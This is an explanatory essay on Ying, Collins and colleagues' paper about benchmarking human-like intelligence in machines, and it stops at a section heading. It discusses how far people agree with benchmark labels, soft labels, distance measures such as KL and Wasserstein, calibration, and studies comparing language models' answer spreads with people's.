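# Lance Ying and colleagues on benchmarking human-like intelligence in machines

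## What does the paper mean by human-like intelligence, and why measure it?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) measure and compare their systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In recent years, many have used benchmark scores to claim that a system behaves as people do. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* that such scores are often poor evidence for this claim. A system can do well on a test of irony or moral judgment without making these judgments the way people do.

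The paper has nine authors, from Harvard, MIT, Cambridge, New York University, Princeton and Johns Hopkins. Lance Ying, who conceived the study and analysed its data, is a doctoral student at Harvard and MIT working on computational models of social reasoning. These are programs that represent how people infer what others believe, want or mean, and cognitive scientists test them by comparing their output with people's judgments. Ying and his colleagues ask AI researchers to test their systems the same way. His co-authors include Katherine Collins, Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum, one of his advisers.

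Ying and colleagues posted the first version on the preprint server arXiv in February 2025, as a position paper. They posted a revised version there in August 2026, and *Open Mind*, a cognitive science journal, published nearly the same text on 21 August. The revision adds a study of human answers and makes narrower claims.

A benchmark consists of items, which are single questions or scenarios, and each item has a benchmark label, the one answer that counts as correct. An item might give a short remark and ask whether the writer meant it ironically. If the label is "ironic", a system that answers "ironic" gets the point, and nobody needs to know how many people would have agreed. The authors make three criticisms of this arrangement:

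- Benchmark designers too often fail to check their labels against what people answer.
- A single label throws away disagreement between people and doubt within one person.
- The tasks are too simple and too unlike the situations in which people use the ability.

Their five recommendations are:

1. Take the answers of actual people, in large enough samples, as the standard of human-likeness.
2. Compare a model of a population with the whole spread of that population's answers.
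3. Collect degrees of judgment and doubt from each person, and compare the model with those.
4. Start from a theory of the ability under test and derive the tasks from it.
5. Design richer tasks that draw out the behaviour people show in ordinary life.

### From Turing's standard to Marr's levels

The paper's first version took its definition from the mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game. By this definition, a machine has human-like intelligence when its behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's. Using Turing's proposal as a definition has good precedent. According to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), AI pioneers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky took it to define the problem and never contemplated running it as a practical test.

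Other people have run the Turing test, and machines now pass it. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had interrogators exchange text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then pick which one was the person. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, in 73% of its games when it was instructed to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang, and in 36% without that persona. They picked ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 23%. To explain their choices, they mostly cited linguistic style and the flow of the conversation, and much less often knowledge or reasoning.

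A few lines of instruction doubled the model's win rate by changing its manner, and it is hard to believe that they also made its reasoning twice as human. The difficulty of meeting Turing's standard depends on the judge and the time allowed, so it is an unreliable basis for comparing a machine's judgments with people's, which is the paper's aim.

The revised version does not cite this experiment, but its definition is much less vulnerable to it. The authors now begin with a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who in 1982 distinguished three levels at which one can understand any system that processes information. The computational level concerns what problem is being solved and why, such as finding the total that diners owe on a restaurant bill. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps, such as writing decimal digits in columns and carrying, or working in binary.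 The implementational level concerns the physical material, such as neurons or silicon. A waiter and a till adding up the same bill can match at the computational level but differ at the other two.

Ying and colleagues define human-likeness as the capacity to produce judgments and behaviour qualitatively similar to people's across a range of cognitive tasks. The comparison covers a system's answers, errors and uncertainty, and how answers vary across a population. They consider only behaviour, which they place closest to the computational level, and leave aside representational alignment, a separate line of research on whether a model's internal representations resemble people's.

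The fit with Marr's levels of analysis is looser than it looks, because errors are classic evidence about the algorithmic level. For example, a waiter who forgets to carry when adding up a bill gets a different wrong total from one who misreads a digit. A test that compares patterns of error therefore gathers evidence about method, even if its designers draw no conclusions about it. Ying and colleagues partly acknowledge this, since one reason they value human disagreement is that it reveals the computations inside people.

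Behaviour can also mislead. The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that a system could produce human-like outputs without genuine cognitive processing, and the authors cite his argument without trying to refute it. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* illustrates the problem with three photographs of what look like a happy baby, a happy monkey and a happy robot. The monkey's expression signifies terror, and the robot's smile is a programmed motion triggered when its software classifies a human facial expression. A definition based only on behaviour can still support claims about resemblance, provided nobody reads them as claims about internal processes.

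### Human-like and human-level

The revision also distinguishes human-level from human-like systems. A human-level system scores at least as well as people on a task, while a human-like system resembles people in its pattern of answers, errors, doubt and disagreement, whatever its score.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, and a typical person gets 80 right, with most people missing the same 20. One system answers all 100 correctly by a method no person would use. It is above human level but not human-like, because it correctly answers the items that people get wrong. Another system gets only 75 right, but its 25 mistakes include all 20 of the items people usually miss, and it is unsure where they are unsure. It is below human level but much more human-like. A third system scores exactly 80 but misses 20 items that almost everyone finds easy, so it would look like a perfect match for a person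 if we compared only scores.

The distinction helps readers interpret current claims about AI. A 2026 comment in *Nature*, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, argues that the machines Turing envisioned have arrived, "in a form both more alien and more human than anyone imagined". Even if the comment is right about AI's level of intelligence, it doesn't show how closely AI's judgments resemble people's.

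### Reasons for wanting likeness

Both versions give two practical reasons for building human-like machines. One is that it would make cooperation easier. People work together by imagining what the other person thinks and will do next, a skill they have practiced all their lives. If a machine reasons like a person, its human partner can use that skill to predict what it will do and spend less effort making sense of surprises.

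The other is simulation. Researchers already use language models as stand-ins for people, to get feedback on a pilot study, rehearse a conflict, test a product or replace some of the participants in social science research. These uses depend on the model behaving as people do. The first version's example is loss aversion, people's tendency to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. A simulated investor without it might well make better decisions than real investors, but would mislead anyone who wanted to know how they behave.

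The argument from simulation is stronger than the argument that human-like machines make better partners. People learn to predict many things unlike themselves, such as lifts and dishwashers, so a machine whose behaviour is consistent and well explained might be as good a partner as a human-like one. The paper cites earlier work on coordination and robot motion to support the link between human-likeness and better partnership. Its own study collected people's answers to benchmark items but did not test whether people work better with a more human-like system.

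The revision adds an argument about subjective tasks, such as judging whether an act is morally permissible, a remark is socially appropriate or a joke is funny. The authors argue that these tasks have no agreed standard of correctness, so a system's answers must be compared with the spread of human answers. That is right if the question is whether a system resembles people. But the comparison is not a standard of good advice, because a survey of moral opinion shows how a human-like system would answer and leaves open what a system should recommend.

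The journal version omits two broader hopes found in the first version. The first version's introduction appealed to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values, and the paper also expressed the hope that human-like machines would learn from few examples, as people do. The journal version mentions alignment only as a neighbouring field with similar ideas about recording disagreement. Dropping both hopes was prudent, since surveying people about benchmark items could not have supported either. It does not mean that the authors have lost interest in how machines learn. In a conversation reported in MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *What children can teach us about building better AI*, Tenenbaum described today's AI as able to start very dumb and become very smart, and called this "nothing like human learning".

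The revised paper also narrows the range of benchmarks its advice covers. The first version already excluded protein structure prediction and weather forecasting. The revision also excludes mathematical theorem proving, where copying human mistakes could do harm, and tests of abstract reasoning at the level of the best human experts, with the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI as the example.

### Why compare AI with people at all?

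If an AI system does its job and people can understand what it does, it is fair to ask why it matters whether it thinks like them. As *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* recounts, Hayes and Ford argued in 1995 that AI should amplify human abilities rather than mimic them, and that the Turing test was a harmful goal because a program could pass only by lying and cheating. In *The argument for single-purpose robots*, a reply to an earlier paper by Tenenbaum and others on machines that learn and think like people, Moerman (2017) found it implausible that a robot might have friends or prefer Scotch to Bourbon, and also undesirable, since the world already had 7 billion people. Hayes and Ford's objection is harder to dismiss than Moerman's, which has little force against the present paper because it is about particular capacities for reasoning and working with people and does not propose an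 artificial person.

In the first version of the paper, Ying and colleagues stated the objection and replied to it in two ways. First, they repeated the benefits of human likeness, which will not persuade anyone who doubts those benefits. Second, they argued that comparing a system's answers with people's is useful even to a builder who doesn't want to make a human-like machine. The comparison shows where the answers differ, which designers, users and those responsible for safety and governance all need to know. A hospital might accept software that reads scans in an inhuman way, but it would still want to know which scans the software misreads that no doctor would.

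The journal version omits both that form of the objection and this reply. The authors concede that it is unclear which applications would benefit most from human-like cognition. They base their case on the scientific value of comparing human and machine intelligence, whatever its practical use, and on the subjective tasks. This case is easier to defend, but it gives up their best practical argument.

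A related worry is that a machine faithful to people would repeat their mistakes. In both versions, the authors say there is no clear answer. They write that nobody should build racial or gender prejudice into a model, but that other biases help people decide with limited time and attention, and a simulation has to include them. In the first version, they suggested publishing the human answers with a second set of "bias-free" labels and letting each researcher choose. The revision omits this suggestion, but it is more careful about whether today's models already share human errors. It cites both work in which language models assumed people to be more rational than they are and work in which models showed content effects, meaning that, like people, they reasoned differently depending on what an argument was about.

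*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) goes further and calls for evaluation methods tailored to AI, either adapted from psychological testing or made from scratch. Ying and colleagues disagree with this less than the title suggests, since they also warn against giving machines psychological tests made for people and accept that human mental categories may not carry over to AI. Purpose-built tests may well be better for learning what a system can do, but anyone who claims that the system resembles people has to find out what people do.

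### "The next Turing tests"

Collins and Griffiths also wrote "The next Turing tests" with José Hernández-Orallo, Lucy Cheke, Laura Weidinger, Umang Bhatt and Stephen Cave. This Policy Forum article appeared in *Science* in August 2026, shortly before the journal version of the benchmarking paper. According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from the Cambridge group to which Bhatt belongs, the seven authors argue that the Turing test lost its standing as a formal benchmark years ago but that its focus on human-likeness still influences discussion of general intelligence and superintelligence. They propose judging AI from three other perspectives.

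Diversity concerns whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role, rather than where it ranks on a single scale that runs up to human level and beyond. Partnership concerns whether working with AI empowers people, including whether it supports their thinking in the long term or leaves them dependent and less skilled. Systemicity concerns the effect on society as a whole, beyond the immediate benefit to one user.

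Similar ideas had come up at a "Next Turing Tests" conference at King's College, Cambridge, in 2025. In *Imitation and Intelligence*, King's E-Lab asks whether Turing's test has already led too far towards building human-like machines. *From Imitation to Insight*, by Villegas Moreno, Calcagno and Broestl, draws on the same meeting in calling for tests of how models learn under constraints and what processes lie behind their behaviour. Such tests would address Marr's algorithmic level, about which the benchmarking paper makes no claims.

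The *Science* article and the benchmarking paper mostly answer different questions. The benchmarking paper is about how to check a claim that a system is human-like, while the *Science* article is about whether human-likeness should be the measure of progress in AI, and argues that it should not. Collins and Griffiths can consistently hold both views, especially now that the revision applies only to benchmarks meant to assess human-likeness. Human-likeness still has a place among diverse AI systems, since a system that stands in for research participants needs a human profile, unlike a weather model.

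The papers differ more on why AI should be human-like. The journal version still describes human-like AI as able to "think and act instead of humans in many scenarios", whereas the *Science* article moves away from replacing people. The benchmarking paper's case for human-like partners also looks incomplete. A machine whose moves people can easily predict might help them think, or might only make it more comfortable to stop thinking, and comparing its answers with theirs cannot show which it does.

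## Do people agree with the answers that benchmarks count as correct?

Recommendation 1 of the paper is to take people's answers as the standard of human-likeness. According to Ying and colleagues, a surprising number of benchmarks that claim to measure human-like performance contain no human data. Their designers adapt a task from psychology, write down the answer they think is correct, and count how often a model gives it. Ying and colleagues want benchmarks to use human data instead, from samples large enough for another team to get similar results.

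The recommendation covers questions of fact as well as matters of taste. In 2015 a photograph of a dress spread online because some people saw it as blue and black and others as white and gold. The dress has a true colour, but a system that always names it correctly doesn't reproduce how people see the photograph. Cognitive scientists who model how people predict the motion of objects likewise try to reproduce people's wrong predictions as well as their correct ones.

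### Two studies of human answers

For the first version of the paper, Ying and colleagues drew 30 items at random from each of ten tasks. Eight tasks came from BIG-Bench, a collection of 204 tasks for language models. The other two came from ToMBench and BigToM, which test theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, want and intend. None of the ten tasks needs specialist knowledge. The team recruited 240 people through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Each person answered the 30 items from one task, which gave about 24 answers per item.

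On average, 63.51% of participants gave the answer that the benchmark counts as correct. Fewer than half did on 80 of the 300 items (26.67%).

For the revised version, Ying and colleagues ran a new study on nine of the tasks, leaving out the one about film dialogue. 117 people gave 2,685 answers and used a second slider to show how confident they were. Average agreement was 69.7%.

| Task | Options | Chance | First version | Revised version | Answers per item, revised version |
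|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple ethical questions | 2 or 3 | 44% | 90% | 88% | 10 |
| BigToM (beliefs and actions) | 2 | 50% | 79% | 82% | 9.5 |
| Dark humour detection | 2 | 50% | 70% | 73% | 22 |
| Social IQA (everyday situations) | 3 | 33% | 69% | 68% | 6 |
| Irony identification | 2 | 50% | 68% | 73% | 9 |
| Moral permissibility | 2 | 50% | 66% | 72% | 11 |
| Fantasy reasoning | 2 | 50% | 63% | 73% | 7 |
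| Film dialogue (same speaker or not) | 2 | 50% | 58% | not used | not used |
| ToMBench ambiguous stories | 4 | 25% | 40% | 53% | 4 |
| Social support (is a remark supportive?) | 3 | 33% | 32% | 45% | 11 |

Dropping the film task explains little of the rise in agreement, because the other nine tasks already averaged 64.1% in the first study. Agreement rose most on Social support and the ambiguous stories, by about 13 points each.

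Ying and colleagues overstated the result in the first version of their paper when they wrote that many tasks had agreement barely above chance. Agreement was that low on Film dialogue, and it was a point below chance on Social support. But on Social IQA, people agreed with the label twice as often as random guessing would.

### How a slider position becomes agreement

The benchmarks ask for a choice between options, but participants in both studies dragged sliders that ran from 1 to 100. The authors then had to turn the slider positions back into choices, and the rule depended on the question:

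- A question with two opposite answers, such as ironic or not ironic, had one slider, and the midpoint of 50 separated the answers. A rating of 52 counts for as much as a rating of 98.
- A question with several written-out answers had a slider for each, and the participant's choice was the answer they rated highest.
- Social support had one slider for three labels. Ratings up to 33 count as unsupportive, the middle third as neutral, and ratings from 67 as supportive.

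The highest-rating rule can record a choice even when a participant barely prefers one option. In one Social IQA item, Jan searches the house at night for fear of a robber, and the question is why. The options are "be safe", "was afraid of criminals" and "secure", and only the second counts as correct. Most participants rated all three as highly likely, so a difference of a few points on a slider decided whether they counted as agreeing with the label.

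An item from ToMBench has the opposite problem. In its story, a neighbour plays loud music at night, and the question is why one of the people he wakes waves to another. All four options instead explain why this person laughs, which he never does in the story. Most participants disagreed with all four options, but the one each participant disliked least still counts as their choice.

### Did the benchmark get it wrong, or did people lack the context?

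In the first version, Ying and colleagues single out an example from Social support. The item "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is labeled "unsupportive". Participants gave it an average rating of 69.4, just inside the supportive third of the scale, with a standard deviation of 21.6. If the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, about 55% of participants found the remark supportive, 40% found it neutral and 5% agreed with the label, so the label looks like a plain mistake.

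It probably isn't one. The task uses data from *It's going to be okay*, Wang and Jurgens's 2018 study of whether people get more or less support online when they reveal their gender. They collected 9,032 pairs of posts and replies from Reddit, StackExchange and Wikipedia, and had three annotators rate how supportive each reply was. These annotators saw the post and the reply together, whereas Ying's participants saw only the reply. The sentence sounds reassuring on its own, but as a reply to someone who has just complained about the quotations, it is a flat contradiction. In the original data, ratings of support correlated strongly with ratings of whether the reply agreed with the post (0.71), so a contradiction would usually have scored low.

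Different cut-offs cannot explain the gap. Wang and Jurgens averaged ratings on a five-point scale and called a reply unsupportive if its average was at least 0.67 points below neutral. On a scale from 0 to 100, that cut-off is about 33, and the one for supportive replies is about 67. Ying and his colleagues also used cut-offs of about 33 and 67, yet the two groups' results fell on opposite sides of neutral. The missing post is the most likely reason.

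Ying and colleagues mention in the first version that participants judged the reply without its context, but still present the example as evidence against the label. It is better evidence that the benchmark item leaves out information that the people who chose the label had. An AI model that gets only the reply is in the same position as Ying's participants, and loses a point for reading it as most people would. Recommendation 1 should therefore also require that the people who supply the standard see exactly what the model sees.

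The paper's complaint about discarded disagreement applies to this dataset. Wang and Jurgens admitted only annotators who matched at least 70% of a set of model answers in training, and removed those who later fell below that level. The remaining annotators agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.766, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Some of that agreement must be due to the screening.

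Other tasks have low agreement for other reasons. In the film dialogue task, the script settles who spoke each line, so the labels are correct, and only 58% of answers are right because the question is hard. Dark humour detection includes a riddle about the difference between jelly and jam, with the answer that "you can't jelly a clown into the tiny car". Ying and colleagues list its label, "joke", among those that do not match human intuition. But somebody clearly wrote it as a joke, and participants who rated it otherwise may have missed the pun. A human-like system would miss it about as often as they do, but the benchmark label is the better standard for testing whether a system can recognise a joke.

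Careless answers could also lower agreement. Ying and colleagues advise other researchers to use attention checks, but they mention none in their account of the first study. Still, carelessness is unlikely to be the main cause. If everyone who read a two-option item properly agreed with its label, 60% of the participants would have to move the slider at random to bring agreement down to 70%. Agreement of about 90% on the simple ethical questions suggests that most people were reading the questions.

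### What an average of 70% can hide

Average agreement is weak evidence about how many labels are wrong. On a benchmark with 100 two-option items, the average would be 70% if 70% of people accepted each label, but also if everybody accepted 70 labels and nobody accepted the other 30. A majority accepts every label in the first case, while everybody rejects 30 of them in the second. The share of items with agreement below half distinguishes these cases, so the 26.67% in the first version is more informative than either study's average.

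Even that figure overstates how often people prefer another answer. Agreement below half means that most participants chose the alternative when an item has two options, but on a four-option item, a label with 40% support can still be the most popular answer if the remaining 60% is spread across the other three.

The first version of the paper gives the mean and standard deviation of agreement for each task, which allows a rough estimate of how the 80 items whose label most participants rejected are spread across tasks. If agreement within each task follows a bell curve, about 27 of them belong to Social support, 22 to the ambiguous stories and 6 to Social IQA, all of which have three or four options. The estimate is probably not far off, because the same method gives the published total of 80 across all ten tasks. That leaves about 25 in the six tasks that always have two options, or one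 in seven of the items in those tasks. About nine of the 25 are film dialogues, where the script determines the correct answer. Without the film dialogues, most participants rejected the label on about one two-option item in nine, which is a bad error rate for an answer key but much less than a quarter.

The results for single items are also noisy. For a percentage *p* from *n* independent answers, the usual 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 24 answers split evenly, that is 20 percentage points either way. The second study had about 10 answers per item, which widens the margin to 31 points, so a result of 50% is compatible with anything from 19% to 81%. The ambiguous stories had only 4 answers each, too few to show much about any one story. Even with 10 answers, an item whose label 60% of people accept would fall below 50% about one time in six. The paper calls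 for robust samples of human data, but it replaced a study of 7,200 answers with one of 2,685.

The averages for whole tasks are more precise, since they pool hundreds of answers, but in the revised version Ying and colleagues misread one of them. They describe the 45% agreement on Social support as below chance, using a chance level of 50%. By the paper's own rule, chance is one divided by the number of options, which is 33% for this task, the figure given in the first version. With 330 answers, the margin of error is about 5 points, or somewhat more because each participant answered many items. Agreement on Social support was therefore low but clearly above chance.

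Neither study tested an AI model, so the results cannot be used to judge whether any particular system is more or less human-like than its benchmark score suggests. But the studies show that a perfect score on most of these tasks would be a poor sign that a system responds as people do. On irony, for example, people in the second study gave the benchmark's answer only 73% of the time.

### How many people does a benchmark need?

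Human answers cost money, and collecting 24 per item for every task in BIG-Bench, with only 30 items per task, would take almost 147,000 answers. In the first version of the paper, Ying and colleagues argued that a small benchmark of well-chosen items can be more revealing than a huge one full of trivial items, and that crowdsourcing sites such as Prolific make it easy to find participants. They concluded that designers could overcome the problem this way, but in the revised version they call it unsolved.

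Some recent research supports the earlier optimism. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026), two researchers at Google, report that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if the designer balances the number of items sensibly against the number of raters per item. They also explain that most researchers use one to five raters per item, when they often need more than ten.

The evidence comes from simulations by Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*. They simulated one model that gives each answer with the same probability as people do, and another with those probabilities mixed with random noise. They based the simulated answers on real datasets, including ratings of offensive comments and unsafe chatbot conversations. They then looked for the smallest set of human ratings that could reliably show that the first model was closer to people.

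The best balance between the number of items and the number of ratings per item depended on the scoring rule. Scores based only on whether the model's most common answer matches the most common human answer usually worked best with many items and one or two ratings each. Scores that compare the whole spread of answers usually needed many ratings per item. On a dataset where people from 21 countries judged whether texts were offensive, a score of the first kind needed 2,500 ratings, at 2 per item, while one based on the spread needed 1,000, at 140 per item.

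This helps the case of Ying and his colleagues, who want benchmarks to record the spread. But at 140 ratings per item, 1,000 ratings cover only seven items, which may be enough to separate two simulated models but not to test moral judgment. The noisy model was also easy to detect because noise made up 30% of the mixture, and smaller differences take more data to detect. Pandita and colleagues did not validate their results by collecting new ratings, because that was beyond their lab's budget. The pessimism about cost in the revised version looks reasonable after all.

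Other work also points to larger samples. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) report in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that even 5 to 10 responses per item are too few for many common scores. More are needed when researchers account for individual raters' habits, since a person who is harsh about one item is likely to be harsh about the next. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), tracking raters across items raised the best number of raters for one set of chatbot conversations from 40 to 100. The same concern applies to Ying's first study, where each participant answered 30 items from one task. By these standards, that study's 24 answers per item were respectable for a first look, but the second study's 10 were too few.

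A designer can also use a pilot study to work out how many raters are needed. For *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark of creative drawing by AI models, the designers first had people rate 30 drawings and measured how well one rater's scores correlated with another's. If that correlation is *r*, a standard formula for the reliability of an average score gives the number of raters needed to reach their target of 0.75 as 3(1 − *r*)/*r*, rounded up. A correlation of 0.39, for example, means 5 raters are needed. To be safe, they used the low end of their estimates for *r*, which gave 12 ratings of each drawing's creativity and 8 of how recognisable it was. They collected 12 of each.

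This takes few resources and makes sense when the aim is a reliable average. It suits Ying and his colleagues' aims less well, because the formula treats disagreement between raters as noise to be averaged out. Twelve ratings can be enough to estimate the average quite well but too few to show whether people fall into two camps.

The choice of people matters too. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) used a checklist to review 115 human baselines, which are measurements of how well people do on the tests given to AI models. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure how people and models differ. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and what resources they could use.

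In the first version of their paper, Ying and colleagues give the number of participants and the recruitment site, but not the participants' countries or first languages. Either could easily change how someone answers questions about irony and dark humour. A larger sample from the same site would reduce the margin of error, but it would not show whose sense of humour the benchmark had measured.

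## How should a model be scored when people disagree or are unsure?

Suppose half of a crowd says the dress in the 2015 photograph is blue and half says it is white. The crowd could be two camps, each sure of what it sees, or undecided people who pick a colour at random. If everyone rates the dress on a slider from 0 ("certainly white") to 100 ("certainly blue"), the camps choose 0 and 100 and the undecided people stay near 50, but the average is 50 either way. The people who argued about the real dress were in camps. Ying and colleagues point out that pooling their answers suggests great uncertainty, even though each person was sure.

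Recommendation 2 is that a model meant to represent a population should reproduce the full spread of that population's answers, including the unpopular ones. Many benchmark designers collect several answers per item but keep only the majority answer. Recommendation 3 is that designers should ask each participant how far they lean towards an answer and how sure they are, then compare the model's answers with those ratings. Both recommendations use soft labels, which record ratings or a spread of answers instead of a single correct answer.

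Ying and colleagues argue that researchers can infer how sure people are from how many choose each answer only if participants are interchangeable, so that each answer is a random draw from the same beliefs. Some researchers think a large enough sample makes it unnecessary to ask for degrees of confidence, because if 70% of people choose an answer, people must be about 70% sure of it. But people who disagree about the colors of the dress clearly aren't drawing their answers from the same beliefs.

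Soft labels, which record the spread of human answers, have already been used in computer vision. In 2019 Griffiths and three colleagues published CIFAR-10H, which adds these labels to images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. If some people take a blurry animal for a cat and others for a dog, the label includes both answers. Training on such labels made image classifiers more robust and better at handling new images. Researchers in pluralistic alignment, who want AI to reflect the range of values in a population, make a similar case for recording disagreement. Ying and colleagues extend this argument to perception, planning and reasoning. That seems right, because people can disagree for reasons other than their values, as when they see the same dress as different colours.

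### Measuring the distance between two spreads

Ying and colleagues suggest two measures for comparing a model's answers with people's, one of which is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If *p* is the share of people who give an answer and *q* is the share of the model's responses that give it, the divergence is the sum of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*) over all possible answers. It is zero when the shares match.

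Suppose people split 60/40 on whether a remark is ironic. One model answers "ironic" 99% of the time and another 55% of the time. Both favor the majority answer, so a benchmark with a single label gives them the same score. Their KL divergences from the human split are about 1.18 and 0.005 nats. The first model's divergence is much larger because it almost never gives the answer that 40% of people chose.

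KL divergence is infinite if a model never gives an answer that some people give. A model that gives the minority answer 1% of the time has about an 82% chance of not giving it in 20 runs, so its estimated divergence would usually be infinite unless the researcher smoothed the answer frequencies. KL divergence also ignores how close answers are to each other. On a slider, a model that answers 51 where people answer 50 scores as badly as one that answers 1.

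The Wasserstein distance avoids both problems. It is the average gap between the model's ratings and human ratings when each model rating is paired with a human one so as to make that average as small as possible. With equal numbers of ratings on a slider, the best pairing matches the two sets in order from lowest to highest. The table compares four models with a population in which half of people answer 10 and half answer 90.

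| Model's ratings | Average rating | Wasserstein distance from people |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Always 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 100 | 50 | 17 |
| Half at 10, half at 90 | 50 | 0 |

The model that always answers 50 has exactly the right average but matches nobody's answer. The distance is also flawed, because it gives the same score, 40, to this model and to the one that always answers 10, which matches half the population exactly. It gives a much better score to a model that spreads its ratings evenly regardless of the question. A distance therefore means little without knowing how random answers and a second sample of people would score. Ying and colleagues also want to know whether a model can explain why the answers form separate peaks, and whether it can answer as a particular sort of person would, such as a utilitarian asked about a moral dilemma.

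### Degrees, doubt and consistency in one person

In the first version of the paper, the evidence for graded judgment is that 57.69% of slider ratings lay between 20 and 80, whereas a yes-or-no label would put each rating at one end. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because that range covers about 60% of the slider, and people dragging it at random would produce almost the same figure. They probably weren't doing that, but the percentage alone doesn't rule it out.

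The second study is more informative because participants also rated their confidence. They often gave intermediate ratings with high confidence. Someone who rates a remark 60 for irony may be quite sure that it is mildly ironic, and a benchmark that treats 60 as doubt would misreport their view. Confidence ratings also help interpret items that divide people. "Life is good. Maybe you should try getting one" drew ratings at both ends of the irony scale. On the most divided items in the second study, participants at both ends were often confident, as with the dress.

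A model that simulates one person must also be as consistent as that person. Suppose there are two moral questions, and half of people answer yes to both while the other half answer no to both. A model that flips a coin for each question matches the 50/50 split on both, but half of its simulated people answer yes to one and no to the other, which no real person in the example does. Scoring each question separately would not reveal this.

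### Why calibration is a different test

Researchers who test how well a model judges its own uncertainty usually measure calibration, which is how well its confidence matches its accuracy. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance. In the revised version, Ying and colleagues separate calibration from matching human uncertainty. The distinction matters because people may be badly calibrated on a question with a known answer, and a human-like model should then be badly calibrated in the same way.

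When people disagree, the two aims can conflict. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* using ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers compared RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, with an imaginary perfect model that exactly reproduces the share of people who chose each answer.

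On a standard measure of calibration error, where lower is better, RoBERTa scored 0.14 and the perfect model scored 0.25. The perfect model did worse because the benchmark always counts the majority answer as correct. If people split 60/40, the perfect model gives the majority answer a probability of 60%, so it looks underconfident. It could improve its score only by being more certain than people are.

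Baan and colleagues then applied temperature scaling, a common adjustment that makes a model's probabilities less extreme. RoBERTa's calibration error fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average distance from the human shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Judging human-likeness by calibration alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that the problem was almost solved.

### Do language models reproduce the spread?

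Ying, Collins, Griffiths and Tenenbaum tried this kind of comparison in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which used 121 board games, mostly new variants of noughts and crosses. About 20 people judged each game before playing it, and the researchers ran each language model 20 times per game. The questions were who would probably win and how much fun the game would be.

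On the first question, the fit between OpenAI's models' judgments and people's improved up to o3 and then got worse with GPT-5. The researchers measured fit with R², the share of the variation in one set of average judgments that another set accounts for. For 78 of the games, they could calculate or estimate the result of perfect play. The models' fit to perfect play rose from 0.38 for GPT-4, when it reasoned step by step, to 0.71 for o3 and 0.82 for GPT-5, compared with 0.62 for people.

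In one game, for example, the board is five by five, three in a row wins, and the first player may not win diagonally. People on average thought the game was even. In every run, GPT-5, set to reason at length, rated the first player as certain to win.

These figures compare averages. Collins and colleagues also used Wasserstein distance to compare full distributions, and found that the models' performance was uneven, especially on fun. For one game, people's ratings of fun had two peaks. Most models didn't reproduce this pattern, but a few did, including GPT-5.

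A much larger comparison, *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), appeared in September 2026 with the same four researchers among its authors. They gathered 258 published experiments on everyday reasoning and tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. They scaled the Wasserstein distance between model and human answers to run from 0 to 1, so a score of 0.10 means a distance of 10 points on a slider from 0 to 100. They also measured the distance between the answers of two random halves of the human participants.

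| Material | Answers spread evenly over all options | Best model | Two halves of the human sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Images | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Video | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

The text result looks quite good, but it depends on how the researchers asked. They told each model to estimate what percentage of a group of people would give each answer. When they instead had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answer the text experiments ten times as a participant, its median distance rose from 0.11 to 0.29, about what a model would get by spreading its answers evenly whatever the question.

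Repeated runs of one model are too alike to match the variation among people. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 showed 72% of the variability of human participants, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38% and Claude Opus 10%. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a study of how people and models interpret words such as "only" and "even", argues that running a model again adds noise around one fixed judgment, while people differ because they interpret things differently.

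The first version of the benchmarking paper asked for comparable numbers of samples from the model and from people. By that standard, 0.29 is the relevant figure, and the headline result in *CogGym* comes from an easier test. Whether that matters depends on how the model is used. A pollster can work with a good forecast of how people's answers split, but someone simulating a town needs the simulated people to differ from each other. If a model plays one person, steady answers may be good. To find out how steady they should be, researchers would have to ask the same people the same question more than once.

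In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 estimated how various groups would answer more accurately than people did, so forecasting disagreement is not an especially human skill either. GPT-4's estimates were off by an average total variation distance of 0.204, compared with 0.250 for people's guesses. Total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to change to make two distributions of answers equal.

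### Why the answers are too narrow

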